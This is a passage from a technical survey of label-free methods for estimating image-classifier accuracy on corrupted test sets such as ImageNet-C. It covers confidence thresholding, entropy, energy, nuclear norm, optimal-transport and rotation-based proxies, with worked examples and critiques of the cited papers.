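The choice of $t$ makes the two terms equal on validation data. The terms can be large, and the estimate stays exact as long as both change by the same amount. The method depends only on how the images are ordered around the threshold. If the same increasing function inflated all of a model's confidences, on clean and corrupted images alike, the threshold would move with the scores and the estimate would not change, whereas average confidence would be wrong on every test set.

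Garg and colleagues give a simple case in which the balance holds exactly. A linear classifier uses one reliable feature and one misleading feature that usually agrees with the label. It makes mistakes when the misleading feature disagrees with the label and the reliable one is weak. As disagreement becomes more common in the test data, misclassified points above the threshold and correctly classified points below it increase in proportion, so the same threshold works at every level of disagreement. The balance can fail if the reliable feature also covers a narrower range than before. Too few correctly classified points then fall below the threshold, and the method overestimates accuracy.

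Thresholding makes the opposite error, underestimating accuracy, when the model is well calibrated. Kivimäki and colleagues drew confidences from a known distribution and made each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence. They then gradually reduced the share of high-confidence predictions, which lowered the true accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence tracked this fall, while thresholding increasingly underestimated accuracy. An image whose confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.6 may fall below the threshold and be counted as wrong, although it still has a 60% chance of being right. This suggests that thresholding often does well with neural networks on corrupted images partly because overconfidence leaves extra wrong predictions above the threshold, which can offset the right ones that fall below it.

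A single threshold also treats all classes alike. In the two-class bird dataset that *ALSA* uses as an illustration, one class still has many wrong predictions at high confidence, while in the other, wrong predictions quickly become rare as confidence rises. The threshold is therefore too low for the first class and too high for the second. The resulting errors in estimated accuracy cancel on the validation set, but not if corruption shifts more predictions into the first class.

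Garg and colleagues proved that thresholding, like any label-free method, needs some limit on how the test data may differ from the source data. A possible change in class proportions is enough to leave the accuracy undetermined. Suppose half of the source images show cats and half show dogs, and 40% of each animal's images are ambiguous. The model calls every ambiguous image a cat, so it is wrong on 20% of all images. The unlabelled test set contains 48% clear cats, 12% clear dogs and 40% ambiguous images. If half of the ambiguous images still show dogs, accuracy is 80%. But the same mix would arise if 80% of the images now showed cats and 40% of each animal's images were still ambiguous. Only 8% of all images would then be ambiguous dogs, and accuracy would be 92%. ImageNet-C rules out the second explanation because its class proportions never change.

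### Entropy, energy and MaNo

The proxies so far use only the largest probability in each row. Entropy uses the whole row. For one image it is $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log k$ when all classes are equal. Negative entropy, the proxy, is the average with its sign reversed, so that it should rise with accuracy:

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

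Two predictions can have the same confidence but very different entropies. If the model gives 0.67 to one class and 0.33 to another, the entropy is 0.63. If it spreads the 0.33 evenly over the other 999 ImageNet classes, the entropy is 2.91. Negative entropy therefore gives the first prediction a much higher score. This helps if, at the same confidence, predictions with one strong alternative are correct more often than those with many weak ones. Otherwise it only adds noise. Guillory and colleagues found that the drop in average confidence predicted accuracy better than the change in entropy on natural shifts.

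With 1,000 classes, negative entropy runs from −6.9 to 0, so estimating accuracy from it requires a fitted line. The threshold method can also use negative entropy in place of confidence, but temperature scaling then has a less predictable effect because it can change the order of images by entropy. In the DenseNet results on ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised the error of the entropy version from 2.6 to 4.9 points and lowered that of the confidence version from 3.3 to 2.5.

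Average energy uses the logits before the softmax. Peng and colleagues define the energy of an image as

$$Z(x) = -T\log\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j/T}$$

and average it over the test set, usually with $T = 1$. In that case the energy equals the logarithm of the confidence minus the largest logit. For a confident prediction the logarithm is close to zero, so the energy is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed. Correctly classified images tend to have large top logits and therefore low energy. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, Peng and colleagues found that average energy rose with severity as accuracy fell. A summary table by Deng and colleagues lists energy as rising with accuracy, which is true only without the minus sign in the formula.

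Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41, and adding 5 to each lowers it to −7.41 without changing any probability. This extra information can help when confidence is saturated near 1, because the top logit can keep falling while the probabilities barely change. It can also mislead, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't keep the level stable. If a corruption raises or lowers all logits by the same amount, average energy changes but every prediction stays the same.

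Peng and colleagues prefer a second score, meta-distribution energy, which applies a softmax across the images of the test set:

$$\text{MDE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_{l} e^{Z_l}} = \log\sum_{l} e^{Z_l} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} Z_i$$

The score depends only on how the energies vary within the set, because adding a constant to every energy changes both terms on the right equally. Two images with energies of −12 and −8 score 2.02, and so do two images with energies of −4 and 0. The score therefore measures something different from average energy, although the paper describes it as a smoother version of that average. The score also grows with the logarithm of the number of images, so test sets of different sizes are comparable only after subtracting $\log n$. All 95 ImageNet-C sets are the same size, so they don't need this correction.

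MaNo, the score that Xie and colleagues propose, starts from a geometric argument. The absolute value of a logit is proportional to the distance between the image's features and the decision boundary for that class. If boundaries run through regions with few images, a large distance should mean a safe prediction. MaNo converts the logits into non-negative numbers $q_{ij}$ that sum to one for each image, and then combines them with a fourth power:

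$$\text{MaNo} = \left(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_{ij}^4\right)^{1/4}$$

The fourth power makes the largest probability dominate the sum. With probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the first contributes 98%. Xie and colleagues prove that the MaNo score decreases as average Tsallis entropy increases, so it is closely related to negative entropy. For 1,000 classes the score lies between 0.001 and 0.178, and it too needs a fitted line to convert it into an accuracy estimate.

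The more original part of MaNo is how it converts logits into probabilities. It uses the ordinary softmax when the model seems certain, and otherwise replaces the exponential $e^z$ with the first terms of its series, $1 + z + z^2/2$. For a logit of 10, the exponential is about 22,000 and the polynomial is 61, so an error in a large logit distorts the result much less. However, the polynomial is flawed because it rises again for very negative logits. It gives a logit of −4 the same weight as a logit of 2, although −4 is strong evidence against a class.

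To choose between the softmax and the polynomial, Xie and colleagues average $-\log p_{ij}$ over all images and classes and use the softmax if the result exceeds 5. This average is always at least $\log k$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes, so the rule as printed always selects the softmax on full ImageNet. They also found that their synthetic test sets generally exceeded the threshold, so their results on corruptions did not use the polynomial. Deng and colleagues describe the rule as comparing 5 with the divergence from a uniform prediction, which equals that average minus $\log k$. Their version can select the polynomial on ImageNet-C, so results reported as MaNo may come from two different scores.

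### A model that puts every image in one class

Suppose corruption makes the model from the worked example classify every ImageNet-C image as a goldfish, with confidence 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other classes. Only 50 of the 50,000 images show a goldfish, so accuracy is 0.1%. Average confidence gives 99%, or 89% after subtracting the validation gap of 10 points. Thresholding gives 100% if the threshold is below 0.99. Negative entropy is −0.13 and MaNo is 0.176 with the softmax, both close to the top of their ranges. Average energy depends on the size of the logits, and large logits would make it as low as it is for a set of easy photographs.

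All six scores fail because they don't change when the outputs for two classes are swapped within a row. If we swap the goldfish probability with the true class's probability for each image in the goldfish model's matrix, we get the matrix of a perfect classifier, but every score stays the same. A fitted line can't help, because it would have to map the same score to both 0.1% and 100% accuracy. Telling the two cases apart requires a score that depends on how predictions are spread over the classes.

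Deng and colleagues note that even without complete collapse, models under shift often predict some classes too often and others too rarely. Their ImageNet-C results for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, seem to show this milder problem. None of the six proxies reached an $R^2$ above 0.55 with that network's accuracy, while a score based only on how often the network predicts each class reached 0.92. On the 3D corruptions, average confidence reached an $R^2$ of 0.97 for the same network, so the weakness depends on the combination of model and corruption. Overprediction of a few classes would explain the pattern, though it may not be the only cause.

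Confidence proxies that ignore which classes are predicted can still work when the classes are unbalanced. Deng and colleagues removed images from some classes of ImageNet-C to create this imbalance. Average confidence and the difference of confidences kept their relation to accuracy even when the rarest class had a tenth as many images as the most common one. With a score based on how evenly predictions are spread across classes, the same imbalance would look like a sign of failure.

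## Proxies based on how predictions spread over the classes

Dispersity describes how evenly a model's predictions spread over the classes. The classes in ImageNet-C are equally common, so a model that predicts some far more often than others, such as one that labels every image a goldfish, must be making mistakes. Two of the measures in this section use dispersity alone, and the rest combine it with confidence.

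### Why corruption pushes predictions into a few classes

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) had people and three networks sort degraded photographs into 16 categories. Under strong noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled almost every image "bottle", while people still used all 16 categories about equally. The networks' favoured categories did not match how common each category was in the training data, so guessing by frequency does not explain them. The favoured categories also usually differed between networks and between types of distortion.

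A simplified picture of the network's last layer suggests why. The layer computes the logit of class $j$ as $w_j \cdot h + b_j$, where $h$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image. Suppose strong noise produces much the same features $c$ in every image, so that $h_i = c + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is what remains of image $i$'s own content. The gap between the logits of classes $j$ and $l$ is then

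$$(w_j - w_l)\cdot c + (b_j - b_l) + (w_j - w_l)\cdot \delta_i$$

Only the last term varies between images. It shrinks as the corruption gets stronger, and the network ends up predicting the class that $c$ favours for every image. That class depends on the network's weights and on the corruption, as in the "bottle" experiment. Deng, Suh and colleagues suggest that milder imbalances arise because the features of shifted images form a few clusters.

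Confidence may not fall when this happens. If $c$ points strongly towards one class, the softmax gives that class a probability near 1. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that for two types of distortion, one of them uniform noise, the confidence of every network tested rose again at some of the higher distortion levels, while the network predicted only a few classes. Ranking those test sets by average confidence would put them in the wrong order.

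The collapse also depends on training. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), a network that had never seen distorted images tended to predict a single class at high distortion, whereas a network fine-tuned on distortions made mistakes more like people's. So spread is probably less informative for models trained on corruptions similar to those in the test sets.

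### How class counts limit accuracy

Let $\pi_j$ be the true share of images in class $j$ and $q_j$ the share that the model assigns to it. The model's correct predictions for the class cannot exceed either share. Adding up over the classes gives

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} \min(q_j, \pi_j) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |q_j - \pi_j|$$

If a model predicts "frog" on 30% of the images and frogs make up 10%, it wrongly calls at least 20% of all images frogs. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the goldfish model's accuracy, which is its actual accuracy.

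The subtracted term is the total variation distance between predicted and true class shares. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) call it the pseudo-label shift in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, they found that average confidence was furthest from accuracy where this shift was largest. The upper limit on accuracy from class counts is therefore lowest on the test sets where confidence is least reliable.

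When predictions spread evenly, however, the limit is close to 100% and barely constrains accuracy. A model that mistakes every cat for a dog and every dog for a cat can have the right class counts and an accuracy of zero. No measure in this section would detect this, because they all use only the prediction matrix, and a perfect classifier could produce the same one. Their success on ImageNet-C depends on corruption usually causing errors that favour some classes over others. In a first check, Deng, Suh and colleagues measured only how evenly the predicted classes were distributed and found a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with accuracy for each of four networks.

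### Measuring spread alone

The entropy of the average prediction, which Deng and colleagues call ClassEntropy, averages the rows of the prediction matrix and takes the entropy of the result:

$$\text{ClassEntropy} = H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)$$

The entropy of the average prediction is 0 when all the probability goes to one class. It reaches its maximum, $\log k$ for $k$ classes (6.9 for ImageNet), when the average prediction is uniform. A model can reach this maximum by predicting every class equally often with full confidence or by giving every class the same probability on every image, so the entropy alone does not distinguish these cases.

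Counting predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities can give a very different result. Suppose a two-class model gives the first class a probability of 0.51 on every image. The average prediction is almost uniform, with an entropy of 0.69, but the predicted classes have an entropy of 0 because the model always predicts the first class.

Class transport distance uses these counts. It is the smallest share of predictions that one would have to move to another class to reach a reference distribution, which Deng and colleagues take to be uniform. Their formula writes the cost of a move as a distance between classes $i$ and $j$. Since they represent each class by a vector with a single 1, any move between different classes costs 1, and the distance simplifies to

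$$\text{CTD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big|q_j - \frac{1}{k}\Big|$$

The class transport distance is the pseudo-label shift for a test set with equally common classes, so on ImageNet-C, one minus this distance is a guaranteed upper limit on accuracy. The distance falls as accuracy rises, unlike most of the other scores. It ignores confidence, so a prediction made with probability 0.3 counts as much as one made with 0.99.

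### The nuclear norm

*Towards Discriminability and Diversity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the nuclear norm of the prediction matrix as a training objective. Training on unlabelled images often pushes the model towards low-entropy predictions, which tends to move images it is unsure about into the most common classes. In a batch of three zebras and one sheep, for example, the model may classify the sheep as a zebra too. Rewarding a large nuclear norm counteracts this. Deng, Suh and colleagues used the same norm to estimate the accuracy of a fixed model.

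The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix $P$. They can be computed from a table with one row and one column per class:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}P^\top P, \qquad C_{jl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,p_{il}$$

A diagonal entry is large if the model often gives that class a high probability. An off-diagonal entry is large if the model often divides its probability between two classes on the same image. Each singular value $\sigma_j$ is the square root of $n$ times an eigenvalue of $C$. Dividing their sum by its largest possible value gives the score:

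$$\text{nuclear norm score} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

When all predictions are fully confident, the off-diagonal entries are zero, and each singular value is the square root of the number of images in one predicted class. For four images and two classes, the denominator is $\sqrt{2\cdot 4} = 2.83$.

| Predictions on the four images | Singular values | Sum | Nuclear norm score | Average confidence |
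|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in each class, all with probability 1 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2.83 | 1 | 1 |
| All in the first class with probability 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Probability 0.5 for each class on every image | 1.41 and 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Average confidence doesn't reflect the collapse in the second row. The nuclear norm does, because here it is the sum of the square roots of the group sizes. Two groups of two give $\sqrt 2 + \sqrt 2 = 2.83$, while one group of four gives only $\sqrt 4 = 2$.

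For two images with first-class probabilities $x$ and $y$, Cui and colleagues give a formula that separates the two ingredients:

$$\|P\|_* = \sqrt{x^2 + (1-x)^2 + y^2 + (1-y)^2 + 2|x-y|}$$

The squares grow as each prediction becomes more certain, and the last term grows as the two predictions move apart. In larger matrices, the sum of all squared probabilities plays the first role. Its square root is the Frobenius norm $\|P\|_F$, and

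$$\|P\|_* \le \sqrt{\min(n,k)}\;\|P\|_F \le \sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}$$

The score is 1 only if both inequalities are equalities. The first is an equality only if all the singular values are the same, which requires predictions to be spread evenly over the classes, and the second only if the classifier is fully confident on every image.

The Frobenius norm and entropy can rise together when there are three classes, although Cui and colleagues describe them as always moving in opposite directions, which is true for two classes. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 have both a larger sum of squares (0.535 against 0.5) and a larger entropy (0.82 against 0.69) than probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The nuclear norm and entropy-based scores can therefore differ on which of two models is more confident.

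The score is not itself an estimate of accuracy and has to be converted into one with a fitted line. If the two classes in the example are equally common, the models in the second and third rows are both right half the time on average, but they score 0.71 and 0.5. With 1,000 classes this particular discrepancy is negligible, since complete collapse scores 0.03 and complete indecision scores 0.001. The goldfish model scores 0.03, compared with 0.99 for a perfect classifier with the same confidence on every image.

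The denominator is meant to make test sets of different sizes comparable, and it does so when there are many images per class. On 1,000 randomly drawn ImageNet images, even a perfect and fully confident classifier would score only about 0.77, because some classes appear several times and others not at all. With 10,000 images, it would score about 0.99. Consistent with this, Deng, Suh and colleagues kept between 20% and 90% of each ImageNet-C test set and found that the score was still strongly related to accuracy.

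They also used a softmax temperature of 0.4 for every proxy they compared. This sharpens the probabilities, which is the opposite of the usual correction for overconfidence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.92 instead of 0.67. All the proxies correlated better with accuracy at low temperatures, although sharpening makes average confidence a worse direct estimate of it. Anyone who applies a published fitted line to a new model needs to use the same temperature.

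Computing the singular values takes on the order of $nk^2$ operations when the number of images $n$ exceeds the number of classes $k$. For an ImageNet-C test set, that is 50 billion operations, which take seconds on a modern processor.

### Information maximisation

A simpler combination subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction:

$$\text{IM} = H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

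The first term, ClassEntropy, rewards spread over the classes, and the second penalises uncertainty about single images. Deng, Suh and colleagues trace the formula to work from 1991 on training classifiers without labels. The formula measures the mutual information between the image and the predicted class, which is how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about that class.

The score is 0.69 for the first set of predictions in the four-image example and 0 for the other two. It is 0 whenever the model gives every image the same probabilities, however confident they are, so it doesn't distinguish a collapsed model from an undecided one, as the nuclear norm does. The two terms have equal weight, so a loss of spread can cancel out a gain in confidence. For example, if a corruption lowers the entropy of the average prediction from 6.9 to 6.4 and the average entropy of single predictions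 from 1.5 to 1.0, the score stays at 5.4, although the model now rarely predicts some classes and is more confident about the rest.

### Confidence optimal transport

Average confidence counts each image's favourite class, with no limit on how many images may choose the same one. Confidence optimal transport, or COT, sets a quota for each class. It assigns every test image a label so that the labels have the same proportions as in the source data, and among all such assignments it picks the one to which the model gives the highest total probability. If $\sigma(i)$ is the label assigned to image $i$, the estimated error is

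$$\text{COT} = \min_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p_{i,\sigma(i)}\big)$$

Lu and colleagues define the same number as a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between the model's predictions and the source labels over all ways of assigning those labels to the images. The distance for one image is the largest difference, over all classes, between its predicted probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the assigned label and 0s elsewhere. Because the probabilities sum to one, this equals one minus the predicted probability of that label.

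Suppose a model gives the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on four images, so its average confidence is 0.80. If the source classes are equally common, two images must be assigned to the second class, and choosing the last two reduces the total probability least. The assigned probabilities are then 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and their average gives an estimated accuracy of 60%. The estimate never exceeds average confidence, because matching the source class proportions can only lower the total. The two are equal when the model's predicted classes already match those proportions.

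The estimate of 60% is still too high. If the quotas are right, a model that puts all four images in the first class is correct on exactly two of them. Lu and colleagues prove only that the estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift, or 25% in the example. The factor of a half arises because a wrong prediction made with a probability just above 0.5 may leave a probability just below 0.5 for the label that the quota requires, so moving it to that label counts as only about half an error. If the quotas are right, the true error is at least the whole pseudo-label shift. One could therefore cap the accuracy estimate at one minus the shift, with almost no extra computation.

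The thresholded variant, COTT, applies the counting rule of average thresholded confidence to these costs. It sets the threshold $t$ by running the assignment on source validation data, then estimates the error on a test set as the share of images whose cost is at least $t$. In the example the costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 gives the correct accuracy of 50%. Lu and colleagues found that many images have costs near zero even when a model does very badly. These low costs pull the average down but have less effect on the count.

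Solving the assignment exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images. Lu and colleagues therefore split large test sets into batches of at most 10,000 images, which take about 10 seconds each, and average the results. An ImageNet-C set needs five batches, so the full pool of 95 sets takes about 80 minutes per model. Without batches, each set would take 125 times as long as one batch, and the pool would take about 33 hours. An earlier paper on the method, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), reports that batches of 2,000 were enough in its experiments.

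COT can overestimate error when batches are small and there are many classes. A random batch of 10,000 ImageNet images has about ten images per class, but rarely exactly ten. If the quotas are set at exactly ten, some correct predictions must be matched to the wrong classes, and COT would estimate an error of about 12% even for a perfect and fully confident classifier. With batches of 2,000, the estimate would be about 27%, or less than 3% if there were only ten classes. Real classifiers are less confident, which reduces the effect, and thresholding on validation batches of the same size should remove part of it.

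Batches may be unnecessary. Labels of the same class are interchangeable, so the cost table needs only one column per class instead of one per label. The table for a full ImageNet-C set would then have 50 million entries, half as many as the table for one batch of 10,000 images with 10,000 labels.

### SoftmaxCorr

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, start from the same class table $C$ as the nuclear norm. They compare it with an ideal table $R$, which has the expected class proportions $d$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

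$$\text{SoftmaxCorr} = \frac{\sum_{j,l} C_{jl}R_{jl}}{\|C\|_F\,\|R\|_F}$$

The score is 1 when every prediction is fully confident and the predicted classes occur in the expected proportions, and 0 when all predictions go to a class with an expected proportion of zero. With equal proportions, the three sets of predictions in the four-image example score 1, 0.71 and 0.71. As with information maximisation, a collapsed model and an undecided one get the same score.

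Tu and colleagues estimate the expected proportions with a second model, the large vision-language model ViT-bigG/14-CLIPA. They run it on the unlabelled test images and average its predicted probabilities. Because they use only this average, some of the model's mistakes on individual images cancel out. On ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs with unbalanced classes, a less accurate vision-language model still gave a useful score, but the true proportions gave a better one.

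Tu and colleagues designed the score mainly for ranking models, but they also tested three single models across ImageNet-C and found Pearson correlations above 0.95. The vision-language model is unnecessary for that pool, because a uniform $d$ would be exactly right, while the estimated one changes with the vision-language model's own errors on corrupted images. Running such a large model on 95 test sets would also probably take far more compute than evaluating the smaller classifier.

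### What each measure assumes about the classes

Suppose a model makes four confident predictions, three for the first class and one for the second. Its accuracy is at most 75% if the four examples are split evenly between the classes, but may be 100% if the true split is also three to one. The prediction matrix is the same in both cases, so what it implies about accuracy depends on the assumed class proportions.

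| Measure | Assumed class proportions | Where the assumption enters | Value for the three-to-one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEntropy | Equal | Entropy is highest for a uniform average | 0.56 out of 0.69 |
| Class transport distance | Equal | The reference distribution $1/k$ | 0.25 (0 is best) |
| Nuclear norm | Equal, implicitly | The maximum in the denominator | 0.97 out of 1 |
| Information maximisation | Equal | The first term | 0.56 out of 0.69 |
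| COT and COTT | Same as in the source data | The quotas | 0.25 for COT with equal quotas (0 is best) |
| SoftmaxCorr | Those estimated by the vision-language model | The diagonal of $R$ | 0.89 out of 1 with equal proportions |

Deng and colleagues write that the nuclear norm avoids assuming any class prior. None appears in its formula, but for fully confident predictions, and at least as many images as classes, the score reduces to

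$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sqrt{\frac{q_j}{k}}$$

which is highest when every $q_j$ equals $1/k$. The earlier paper by Deng, Suh and colleagues is more accurate on this point, stating that the measure implicitly assumes no strong label shift. The nuclear norm is simply more forgiving than the others. Its curve is flat near the maximum, so a three-to-one split costs it only 3%, and even nine to one costs 11%. This helps explain why it still works on moderately unbalanced test sets. It also means that the nuclear norm barely reacts to a slight excess of predictions in some classes, even when the excess is a real sign of failure.

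Deng and colleagues also describe COT's reference as uniform, whereas Lu and colleagues use the class proportions of the source data. The difference matters only if the source classes are unbalanced. With either reference, if the assumed class proportions differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.10, the error estimate changes by at most 10 points. For a perfect, fully confident classifier, it would change by the full 10 points, giving an estimated accuracy of 90%.

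For strongly unbalanced test sets, Deng, Suh and colleagues tried replacing $k$ in the nuclear norm's denominator with a smaller number of main classes. On ImageNet they used $1000 - 80(1-r)$, where $r$ is the number of images in the ten rarest classes divided by the number in the ten most common. An $r$ of 0.1 gives 928 classes and raises the score by about 4%. They chose the constant 80 by experiment and present the correction as a starting point.

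The correction needs an estimate of $r$, which came from applying a standard label-shift method to the model's predictions. That method assumes that images within each class look the same as before and only the class proportions have changed. Corruption breaks this assumption. If noise makes a model classify half of a balanced test set as "bottle", the method may overestimate the share of bottles, and the correction would then raise the failing model's score.

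## Proxies that use transformed images, source data or other models

Some errors, such as swapping cats and dogs, cannot be detected from the prediction matrix alone. The proxies in this section add other evidence, such as the training data, altered copies of the test images or a second model's predictions. They often need extra training or labels, and some need too much of either to be practical for a pool of 95 test sets.

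| Proxy | Extra evidence | Main cost | Needs a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | Rotated test images | Retraining the model with a second output layer | Yes |
| Effective and consistency invariance | One altered copy of each image | A second run of the model | Yes |
| Vicinal risk proxy | Altered copies and other test images | A second run and a few seconds of arithmetic | Same as the proxy it modifies |
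| Fréchet regression | Features of the training data | Running the model on many labelled synthetic sets | Yes |
| Projection norm | Weights after further training | Training a network for every test set | Yes |
| Gradient norm | Features and last-layer weights | Very little | Yes |
| Disagreement | A separately trained copy | Training the copy once | No |
| Agreement-on-the-line | A collection of models | Running all of them on every test set | Yes, but without test labels |
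| FRAP | A vision-language model | Running that model on every test set | No |
| MetaEvaluator | A pool of reference models | Labelled reference sets for each new model | A shared network replaces it |

### Rotation prediction

Rotation prediction measures the model's accuracy on a second task that needs no human labelling. The researcher rotates each test image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and has the network predict the angle. Deng, Gould and Zheng train a network with two output layers, one for the class and one for the angle, which share all the earlier layers. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. A fitted line then converts rotation accuracy into an estimate of classification accuracy.

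The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500 labelled synthetic sets, 75 with the main corruptions and 425 with three random changes such as sharpening or a shift in colour temperature. The estimates became stable with more than 200 sets.

Their explanation is that both tasks depend on the same features, so a shift that damages the features lowers both accuracies. However, the two accuracies may not fall by the same amount. A heavily blurred photograph of a bird may still show which way up it is, because the sky is at the top, when the species is no longer recognisable. A ball has no right way up, so its rotation may be hard to predict even from a perfect photograph. Rotation accuracy also has a floor at 25%, the level of guessing, and two test sets at that floor get the same estimate even if the model classifies one much better.

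On clean CIFAR-10 images, VGG-11 predicted 91.3% of rotations correctly and ResNet-26 predicted 87.8%, although ResNet-26 classified the images slightly more accurately. Each network therefore needs its own fitted line for estimating classification accuracy from rotation accuracy.

The main obstacle is that a model already in use has no rotation layer. Retraining it with one produces a different model, although clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for three networks. Deng, Gould and Zheng also tried jigsaw puzzles as the second task. Puzzle accuracy also correlated with classification accuracy, but training on the puzzles lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 points.

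### Invariance to a transformation

Invariance scores compare an existing model's prediction for an image with its prediction for an altered copy, such as a rotated or greyscale version. Liu and colleagues describe two such scores. Effective invariance is the product of the two confidences if the predicted classes match, and zero otherwise. Consistency invariance is the probability that the model gives, on the altered copy, to the class it predicted for the original.

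Suppose a model classifies an image as a cat with confidence 0.9. If it classifies the rotated copy as a cat with confidence 0.8, effective invariance is 0.72 and consistency invariance is 0.8. If it instead classifies the rotated copy as a dog with probability 0.5 and gives "cat" 0.4, effective invariance drops to 0 but consistency invariance only to 0.4. Each proxy is the average of its per-image scores over the test set.

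Neither average is an estimate of accuracy. Networks trained on upright photographs often misclassify rotated ones, so a perfect classifier of upright images could have a low score. For a fixed model, a fitted line can correct for this if rotation lowers the score by a similar amount across corruptions.

Both scores fail on the collapsed model from earlier, which predicts goldfish with confidence 0.99 for every image. A model whose predictions don't depend on the image is perfectly invariant, so this one would very likely predict goldfish for the rotated copies too, with scores of about 0.98 and 0.99.

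### The vicinal risk proxy

The vicinal risk proxy modifies any proxy that assigns a score to each image, including average confidence and the invariance scores. It replaces the image's score with an average over similar test images, which reduces the influence of a single misleading confidence. If $\hat\ell_j$ is the original score of image $j$, the new score of image $i$ is

$$v_i = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}\,\hat\ell_j}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

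and the proxy is the mean of $v_i$ over the test set. The similarity $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the model's probabilities for rotated copies of the two images. It is zero if the model predicts different classes for the copies. "Vicinal" therefore refers to the model's outputs, and two images that look nothing alike can be neighbours.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the artistic rendering that one model misclassified with confidence 0.991. Four neighbours had confidences of 0.207, 0.217, 0.721 and 0.525 and similarities between 0.65 and 0.82, which gave that model a new score of 0.431. The model that had classified the rendering correctly with confidence 0.245 got a new score of 0.839, so the new scores rank the two models correctly on this image.

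They expect this to help rank models but not test sets. Across 140 models, the vicinal score of a single image separates the models that classify it correctly from those that don't. They argue that no single image can separate test sets in the same way, because different test sets have no images in common. This argument is weaker for ImageNet-C, where every set contains versions of the same photographs.

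The formula itself gives a better reason. Reordering the sums shows that the proxy is a weighted average of the original scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j\,\hat\ell_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_i \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_l s_{il}}$$

If all images with the same predicted class are equally similar, every $w_j$ is 1 and the proxy equals the plain average confidence. Smoothing then changes individual scores but not their average over the test set, so any improvement must come from unequal weights. Liu and colleagues tried equal similarities on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings, and got a Pearson correlation of 0.738 with the models' accuracies, against 0.736 for plain average confidence.

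With the dot product, the similarity of two confident predictions is roughly the product of their confidences. The weight $w_j$ is then image $j$'s confidence on the rotated copy divided by the average for its predicted class, so confident images count more. For two images with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 on both versions, the plain mean is 0.70 and the weighted mean is 0.76. When corruption lowers a fixed model's confidence, both means usually fall, so weighting should barely change the order of the test sets. Liu and colleagues found that it brought no noticeable improvement across the 95 sets.

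Once the model has run on the rotated copies, the remaining calculation is fast and added about three seconds on 30,000 images. It does not have to search for neighbours because the predicted class defines the groups, and Liu and colleagues limit each image to 150 neighbours.

### Distance from the training data

To compute the Fréchet distance, Deng and Zheng take the network's features for the training and test images from the layer just before the output and summarise each set by its mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

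$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_{\text{train}} - \mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{train}} + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_{\text{train}}\Sigma)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the distance simplifies to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 in training, test sets with means of 2 and −2 and the same standard deviation are equally far away, even though one may contain unusually easy images and the other unusually hard ones. Corruptions rarely make images easier, so the distance has a clearer relation to accuracy on a corrupted pool than it might elsewhere.

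Deng and Zheng fit the line on a "meta-dataset" in which each item is a whole labelled test set. To build each test set, they cut the objects out of photographs, put them on a random background from another collection, and apply three of six transformations, such as rotation and changes in brightness or sharpness. They made 1,600 sets for natural images, 1,000 for fitting and 600 for validation, and found a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 between distance and accuracy. Replacing the background requires an outline of every object, which their source collection supplied. Most ImageNet images lack these outlines, so researchers who apply the method there usually rely on whole-image changes.

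They also trained a small neural network for the regression. Its inputs are the distance, the mean vector and a compressed version of the covariance matrix, which come to 4,097 numbers for ResNet-50's 2,048 features. The mean vector adds information about the direction of the shift, which the distance lacks. But a regression with thousands of inputs can also learn patterns specific to the synthetic sets, which is less of a risk for a line fitted to the distance alone because it has only two parameters.

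### Further training and gradients

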